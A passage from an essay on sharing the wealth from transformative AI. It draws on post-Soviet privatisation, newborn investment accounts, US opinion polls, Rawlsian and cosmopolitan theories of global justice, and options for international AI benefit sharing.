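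The vouchers explain only part of Russia's later inequality. In 1995 the government borrowed from a few banks and pledged large stakes in oil and metal companies as security. It didn't repay the loans, and the banks auctioned the stakes, often to themselves or their allies at low prices. This would have made a few people very rich even if every citizen had kept their voucher.

Czechoslovakia's rules were stricter. Adults paid about a week's wages for a book of points, which they could use to bid for shares but couldn't sell. In the first round they handed more than 70% of the points to investment funds, after one fund promised to pay back ten times the price of the book and others made similar offers. Once the funds had the points, savers had little power over the managers. A fund could hold at most 20% of a company, but a bank could set up several funds. The largest funds mostly belonged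 to banks in which the state still had a big stake, so control of many companies passed to a few institutions.

Some fund and company managers then moved assets into businesses they owned, leaving other shareholders with the empty company. Czechs called this "tunnelling". In *Coase versus the Coasians* (2001), Edward Glaeser, Simon Johnson and Shleifer compared the Czech Republic with Poland. Poland made companies disclose much more and had an independent regulator with a reason to enforce the rules, though the two countries had similar laws on paper in many other areas. The Czech Republic relied mainly on its courts and had no securities commission until 1998. Poland's stock market grew, while hundreds of companies left the Czech exchange.

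The comparison makes a good case for disclosure but overstates its effect. The voucher scheme put Czech companies on the exchange, whereas many Polish companies chose to join, so more Czech than Polish companies would probably have left under any rules.

| Rule | Russia | Czech Republic | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | People could sell vouchers at once | People couldn't sell points, but could sell the shares they bought | Banning the sale of vouchers didn't keep control spread out |
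| Funds | Funds collected some vouchers; insiders got most shares | Funds collected most points | Managers gained control without owning most of the wealth |
| Disclosure | Weak; managers often kept share registers | Weak until the late 1990s | Small shareholders couldn't see or stop transfers of assets |

A ban on sales, such as the one Growiec and colleagues want for UBC, would therefore not be enough alone. Citizens would also need a way to replace fund managers and to sue those who cheat them. Large AI companies today face far better auditing than Russian factories did, so open theft is less likely. But the pressure to sell could be as strong as it was in Russia if people lost their wages before their shares paid enough to live on.

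### Do shareholders vote differently?

Owning shares might change politics even if the shares carry no votes. The economists Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo tested this before Israel's 2015 election and published the results as *Valuing Peace* in 2019. They recruited about 1,300 likely voters and randomly gave most of them Israeli or Palestinian financial assets, or money to buy such assets, worth roughly $50 or $100. These people could trade for up to seven weeks. The others received no assets, and nobody received political messages.

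People with assets became about five percentage points more likely to vote for parties that supported the peace process. They couldn't expect one vote to raise the value of such small holdings. Jha and Shayo attribute the change to trading, which they say made people more aware of what conflict costs the whole economy and less opposed to concessions for peace.

The random assignment makes this strong evidence that even a small financial stake can change how people vote. It doesn't show that shares make people defend democracy or equal incomes. In a later experiment in England, Yotam Margalit and Shayo gave people money to invest in shares, and the investors moved to the right on questions about equality and personal responsibility.

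Both results matter for UBC because citizens who own shares may resist a government that tries to seize their shares, but may also become less willing to tax the largest owners. In the running example, the 90 people with small holdings under MIDDLE might vote against moving to HIGH even though HIGH would give them more. But they might not, because people who lived on their dividends would have much more at stake than someone with $100 to invest for seven weeks.

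### Investment accounts for newborns

The United States has begun a small programme that gives children capital. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into a "Trump account" for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028 whose parents sign up. Families and others can together add up to $5,000 a year. The money must go into cheap funds that track an index of mainly American companies, and the child generally can't withdraw it before the year they turn 18.

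If the fund grows 7% a year, $1,000 becomes about $3,400 after 18 years. A family that also adds $5,000 at the end of each year will have about $173,000, or 51 times as much. The accounts will be very unequal despite the equal government grant, because rich families can add more money. The technology executive Michael Dell and his wife Susan have pledged $250 each for 25 million children, mostly ones too old for the $1,000, but that doesn't reduce the inequality much.

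The accounts give children an income right and, eventually, something to sell, but the index fund's manager normally votes the shares. The amounts are also tiny. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year, so the grants buy about $3.6 billion of shares a year, less than 0.01% of the American stock market. Adults get nothing, though they would be the first to lose their jobs if transformative AI came soon.

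Britain's Child Trust Funds show how such a programme can end. From 2005 the government gave at least £250 to each child born since September 2002. A new government took office in 2010 and stopped the payments for children born from January 2011, but children who already had accounts kept them. This supports the idea that assets in a person's own name are harder to take away than future payments. It also shows that a government can exclude later generations from a programme without seizing anyone's property. Hundreds of thousands of young adults never claimed their accounts, often because they didn't know they had one.

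### What people say they want

In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 Americans about Sanders's proposal to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public" (*June 2026 AI Survey*, 2026). Support was 64% among the half who read that Sanders had proposed this and 69% among the others, who read only that "a Senator" had. Chance could produce a five-point gap in samples of this size. The gap was larger among Republicans, whose support was 59% without Sanders's name and 48% with it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

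The question had no "don't know" option, no arguments against the idea and no mention of votes or payments. People could say yes whether they wanted a yearly cheque, wanted the public to run AI companies, or had never thought about the idea before.

Support looks weaker when people must choose among ideas or hear objections. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), respondents could tick any number of policies on a list. A tax on AI that would pay people a dividend came first, but only 39.9% ticked it. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) asked for people's views on 79 policies after short arguments on each side. Most policies still had more supporters than opponents, but job training and other labour-market policies did significantly better than ownership schemes, which CSAIP describes as less familiar. Americans may also prefer training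 because they still expect to work, an assumption that transformative AI would overturn.

The word "government" seems to matter too. Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025) found that 56% of voters disapproved of the federal government taking a large stake in a private company. That poll wasn't about AI and took place ten months earlier, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But a fund "owned by the American public" would need a government body to run it, and many people may support a fund described as publicly owned but reject the same fund described as government-run.

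Large majorities also support limits on private control of AI. In a poll published by Climate Power (2026), 69% agreed that AI decisions "should not be left alone to a small group of private tech companies", though the statement didn't say who else should make them. In Verasight's June survey, 81% wanted the federal government to have the power to block a dangerous AI system, more than wanted the stock transfer. Many people therefore seem to want some public control whether or not the public owns shares. People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) describes a poll, limited to Democratic voters, in which far more people supported public "ownership and operation" of AI than opposed it.

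None of these polls asked whether people would give up money for control. A question based on the running example could offer a choice between $5,600 a year with no say over AI companies and $5,000 a year with voting shares. The answers would show roughly how much people think a vote is worth, and we need that estimate to weigh control against income in a welfare function.

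## Deciding whether people in other countries count

The Sanders bill would spend its fund's payouts in the United States. Its sponsor expects $1,000 a year for each American, but the same money would come to a little over $40 a year each if everyone on earth shared it. All the rankings so far have counted only the people of a single society, so a national fund that owned half of an AI industry could rank first even if it did nothing for anyone abroad.

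### Adding people abroad to the running example

Suppose a second country has 100 people who own no AI capital and, like the 90 non-owners in the first country, can earn nothing by themselves. The table adds two options. In one, the owners under LOW also pay for foreign aid worth 0.7% of output, the United Nations' target for rich countries. In the other, the first country divides HIGH's payments among all 200 people.

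| Option (invented figures) | Each non-owner at home | Each owner at home | Each person abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | 2.4 | 98.4 | 0 |
| MIDDLE | 5 | 55 | 0 |
| HIGH | 5.6 | 19.6 | 0 |
| LOW with aid | 2.4 | 97.6 | 0.08 |
| HIGH shared with everyone | 2.8 | 16.8 | 2.8 |

If only people at home count, maximin ranks HIGH first. If everyone counts, LOW, MIDDLE and HIGH tie, because each leaves some people abroad with nothing. Replacing the tax with a public fund or personal shares doesn't break the tie, because these also pay nothing abroad. LOW with aid ranks above HIGH when everyone counts, even though the aid is tiny and non-owners at home get less than half as much as under HIGH. Anyone who finds that ranking absurd has a reason to give the poorest people extra weight instead of absolute priority.

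Sharing HIGH with everyone ranks first when people in other countries count. But it halves the payment to the 90 non-owners at home, who can vote against it, and the 100 people abroad have no vote.

### Why poor countries may stop catching up

The second country would need less help if it could grow rich by itself. Over the past 75 years or so, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to the poor countries' underused workers, who become much more productive when a country imports modern machines and methods. If machines can run without workers, this advantage disappears, and income differences between countries will roughly follow their initial differences in capital per person.

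Poor countries could also lose income outright. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) model a country that exports goods made with cheap labour, which richer countries combine with capital. World output is *K*^*α* *L*^(1 − *α*), where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *α* is capital's share of income. AI that replaces labour raises *α*. As an invented example, suppose there are two units of capital for each unit of labour and *α* rises from 0.3 to 0.5. World output grows by 15%, but labour's share drops from 70% to 50%. Labour's total income therefore falls by 18%, which makes a country that relies on selling labour poorer.

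Within one country, a government could tax the winners and compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no global system exists to do this when the winners live in one country and the losers in another.

Their result is less bleak in the long run if workers remain useful. Higher returns lead people to build more machines, which raises wages again, and in the simplest version of the model workers end up better off. But if machines can fully replace workers, all the long-run gains go to the owners of natural resources. Some poor countries have plenty of natural resources, and American companies are already building data centres in the Gulf states because of the energy there. Resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, though, and much of that doesn't stay in poor countries. Trammell and Patel note that foreigners own about half of South Africa's resources.

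### What can a poor country tax?

Growiec and colleagues include foreign owners in their model and find that when profits go abroad, incomes at home can look more equal because the richest owners aren't part of the population, but the country as a whole has less. Its government can't give citizens shares in foreign-owned machines without buying or seizing them. It can tax machines on its territory, but there may be few of them. According to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*, about 75% of the data centre capacity under construction in September 2025 was in the United States.

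A government could instead tax what AI companies sell to its people. Growiec and colleagues mention a plan to base each company's contribution to a capital fund on its domestic sales, because a company can move its data centres but not its customers. Korinek and Stiglitz also want international tax rules that let countries tax transactions within their borders. Such rules would help India much more than a country whose people have almost nothing to spend.

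Countries that do have machines may struggle to tax them without other countries' cooperation. Trammell and Patel expect capital to become more mobile for several reasons. Equipment will wear out or become obsolete faster, so owners will have to decide sooner where to put its replacement. Robot factories won't need skilled workers nearby. Some might run in international waters or in space, where no government has the right to tax them.

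High returns would speed up the shift, because a low-tax country that attracted all new investment could soon hold most of the capital. Today, large countries can punish a tax haven with little harm to themselves because its economy is small. A haven full of self-running factories might outgrow the countries trying to punish it, and could threaten them economically or militarily.

The danger may be smaller than this suggests, because investors also care about secure property, reliable power and the risk of war. A country can tax land without driving it abroad, but it can't collect more than the land earns. Dividends reach shareholders wherever a company moves, so tax competition strengthens the case for a public fund or personal shares over a UBI funded by a national tax. This applies only to countries that can get the shares. Norway bought its foreign shares with oil money, but most poor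 countries have no similar surplus.

The global tax on capital that Trammell and Patel favour would end this competition, but they admit that agreeing on one would be hard. Recent experience supports their pessimism. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinational companies, but in June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American groups from its main rules.

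### Rawls's duty of assistance

Rawls did not apply the difference principle to the world. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he imagines representatives of peoples, rather than of individuals, choosing rules for how their societies treat one another. They agree to respect each other's independence, keep treaties and honour human rights. They also accept a duty to assist "burdened societies", which lack the resources, skills or traditions they need to maintain just or decent institutions. The duty ends once a society can manage its own affairs, and after that Rawls sees no injustice in one people being far richer than another.

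Rawls defends this cut-off by describing two equally rich countries. One industrialises, while the other prefers a more leisurely life. Decades later the first is twice as rich, and Rawls thinks it would be wrong to tax it to benefit the second, which made its own choice. He also believes that a country's wealth depends mostly on its political culture and its people's efforts, and points out that Japan prospered with few natural resources.

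Transformative AI would greatly weaken this defence. Japan grew rich through its people's work. If work earns almost nothing, a well-governed country with little capital could stay poor whatever it chose. Rawls's own duty might then require rich countries to supply capital, or to keep paying indefinitely, because good institutions can't survive if nobody can pay for them. The duty would still set a minimum without limiting inequality above it. If decent institutions required 2 units per person in the running example, the first country would owe 200 units. If that came out of HIGH's payments, each non-owner at home would be left with 3.6 units.

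Cosmopolitans, who think justice is owed to individuals wherever they live, ask for more. The philosopher Charles Beitz argued in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) that being born in a country with oil is as arbitrary as being born talented. He also argued that trade had made the world a single system of cooperation, so the difference principle should apply to everyone in it. On that view, HIGH shared with everyone beats both HIGH and the version that pays only for decent institutions.

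An automated economy might trade very little with poor countries, which would undermine the argument from cooperation just when those countries most needed help. Beitz later stopped relying on that argument. He held instead that people belong in the agreement because they can form a sense of justice and a plan for their lives, which would still be true in an automated economy.

The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that rich countries harm poor people by imposing international rules that keep them poor, such as the rule that whoever seizes power in a country may sell its resources and borrow in its name. He proposed a Global Resources Dividend, under which governments would pay a small part of the value of the resources they use or sell, raising about 1% of the world's income. A dividend of that size under HIGH would give each person abroad only 0.07 units. His argument could support larger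 payments if the rules governing AI made poor countries worse off, for example through patents or limits on chip exports. But export limits may also keep dangerous systems from people who would misuse them, so applying his argument to those limits would require weighing the harm they do against the harm they prevent.

These philosophers wrote about wealth and institutions, not computing, but their theories imply different things about who should control computing capacity. Rawls cares about peoples' independence. A country whose hospitals and tax office run on AI that a foreign government can switch off is not very independent, however much aid it receives. His theory may therefore give poor countries a stronger claim to some control of computing capacity than to an equal share of the income from it. Cosmopolitans would ask whether that control benefits individuals. Giving a dictator a data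 centre makes the state more independent but could leave its citizens worse off, as oil has in some countries.

### Sharing money, access or control

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) distinguish three things that countries and companies could share: the financial proceeds of AI, access to AI systems, and the resources needed to build and run them. These three forms of sharing give recipients very different rights.

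| What is shared | What recipients decide | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Money, as aid or dividends | How to spend it | The donors or the fund's managers |
| AI systems over the internet | What to use them for | The provider or its government, at any time |
| Models that people can download | How to run and adapt them | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |
| Computing hardware in the recipient country | What the machines do, unless the exporter keeps a remote lock | The recipient's government; the exporter can refuse repairs and new chips |

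Money is the most flexible thing to share, since recipients can spend it on food, vaccines or computers. An international body could buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and pay dividends abroad. The dividends would tend to rise as AI companies took over more of the economy. But the record of foreign aid is discouraging. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the 0.7% target in 2023.

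Recipients abroad, unlike citizens with a UBI, can't vote for the people who could cancel their payments. This makes the payments closer to charity, even if a law promises them. An international fund would be harder to cancel than one country's aid budget, but governments can also freeze foreigners' assets, as Western governments froze Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

Access is cheaper to provide, because serving one more user costs a company little compared with building the system. It can still be expensive for the user. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Subsidies could solve the price problem, but about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet. Access is most useful while people can use AI to earn money, and it does little for someone who can neither sell their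 work nor afford what the machines make.

It also creates dependence. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading AI state could withdraw what it promised, or demand that recipients use only its companies' cloud services. Downloadable models avoid this because no one can recall them, but that also means no one can take them back from terrorists. Sharing hardware raises a similar conflict between safety and recipients' independence. Controls built into chips might stop people from training dangerous models, but whoever held the key would keep some control over how recipients used the chips.

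Current plans are much more modest. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) proposes a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion in voluntary contributions. It would help the least-equipped countries get basic skills, data, models and computing power over two to four years. Donors, UN bodies and recipients' representatives would steer it. UN News (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres told a summit in New Delhi that the target was $3 billion, less than 1% of one technology company's yearly revenue. Split equally among the 92 countries the UN classes as vulnerable, $3 billion would come to about $33 million each.

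That could pay for a small national computing centre and some training. It would not give these countries a meaningful share of AI's income, and the training would lose much of its value if AI took over nearly all work. Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reported that Guterres had not yet presented his recommendations for the fund.

### What countries without AI firms can bargain with

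Rich countries might share more if they needed something in return. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that the United States could offer money or monitored access to advanced models to win support for international agreements on AI. Poorer countries could trade their cooperation on safety rules or chip controls for a share of the gains. In Nash's model, they would be offering something the other side can't get without a deal. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, fear that such deals would mostly strengthen the United States and China, because poorer countries would have to choose one of them as a supplier.

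They see more promise in customers. India is OpenAI's second-largest market, so it could demand computing capacity or access to the best models in return for letting companies sell there. But this power may not last, because if Indians lose their wages, they will have less to spend and their market will be worth less to foreign companies. Countries that supply something essential are in a stronger position. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines advanced chip factories need, and the United States has needed Dutch and Japanese help to enforce its limits on chip exports. Few poor countries have anything comparable, apart from some minerals and sites with cheap energy.

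Countries that win a promise through bargaining also need it to be kept after they lose their bargaining power. Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, therefore ask the G7 for "enforceable guarantees" of lasting access to computing power, data, models and platforms. It is unclear who would enforce them. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought all 193 member states to Geneva (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). A meeting like that lets small countries object to a broken promise, but it can't force a company to restore their access.

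Countries could build a rival system without relying on anyone's promise. A memo published by the Paris Peace Forum urges "bridge powers", capable countries other than the United States and China, to pool their computing power and researchers and train advanced models together. It counts more than €20 billion of European computing capacity, some of it only planned, and warns that rising costs will soon put the leading models out of reach. Members would gain real control, but they would mostly be countries that are already fairly rich. A country outside the group would still own no machines, but a third supplier would make it easier to refuse bad terms from the other two.
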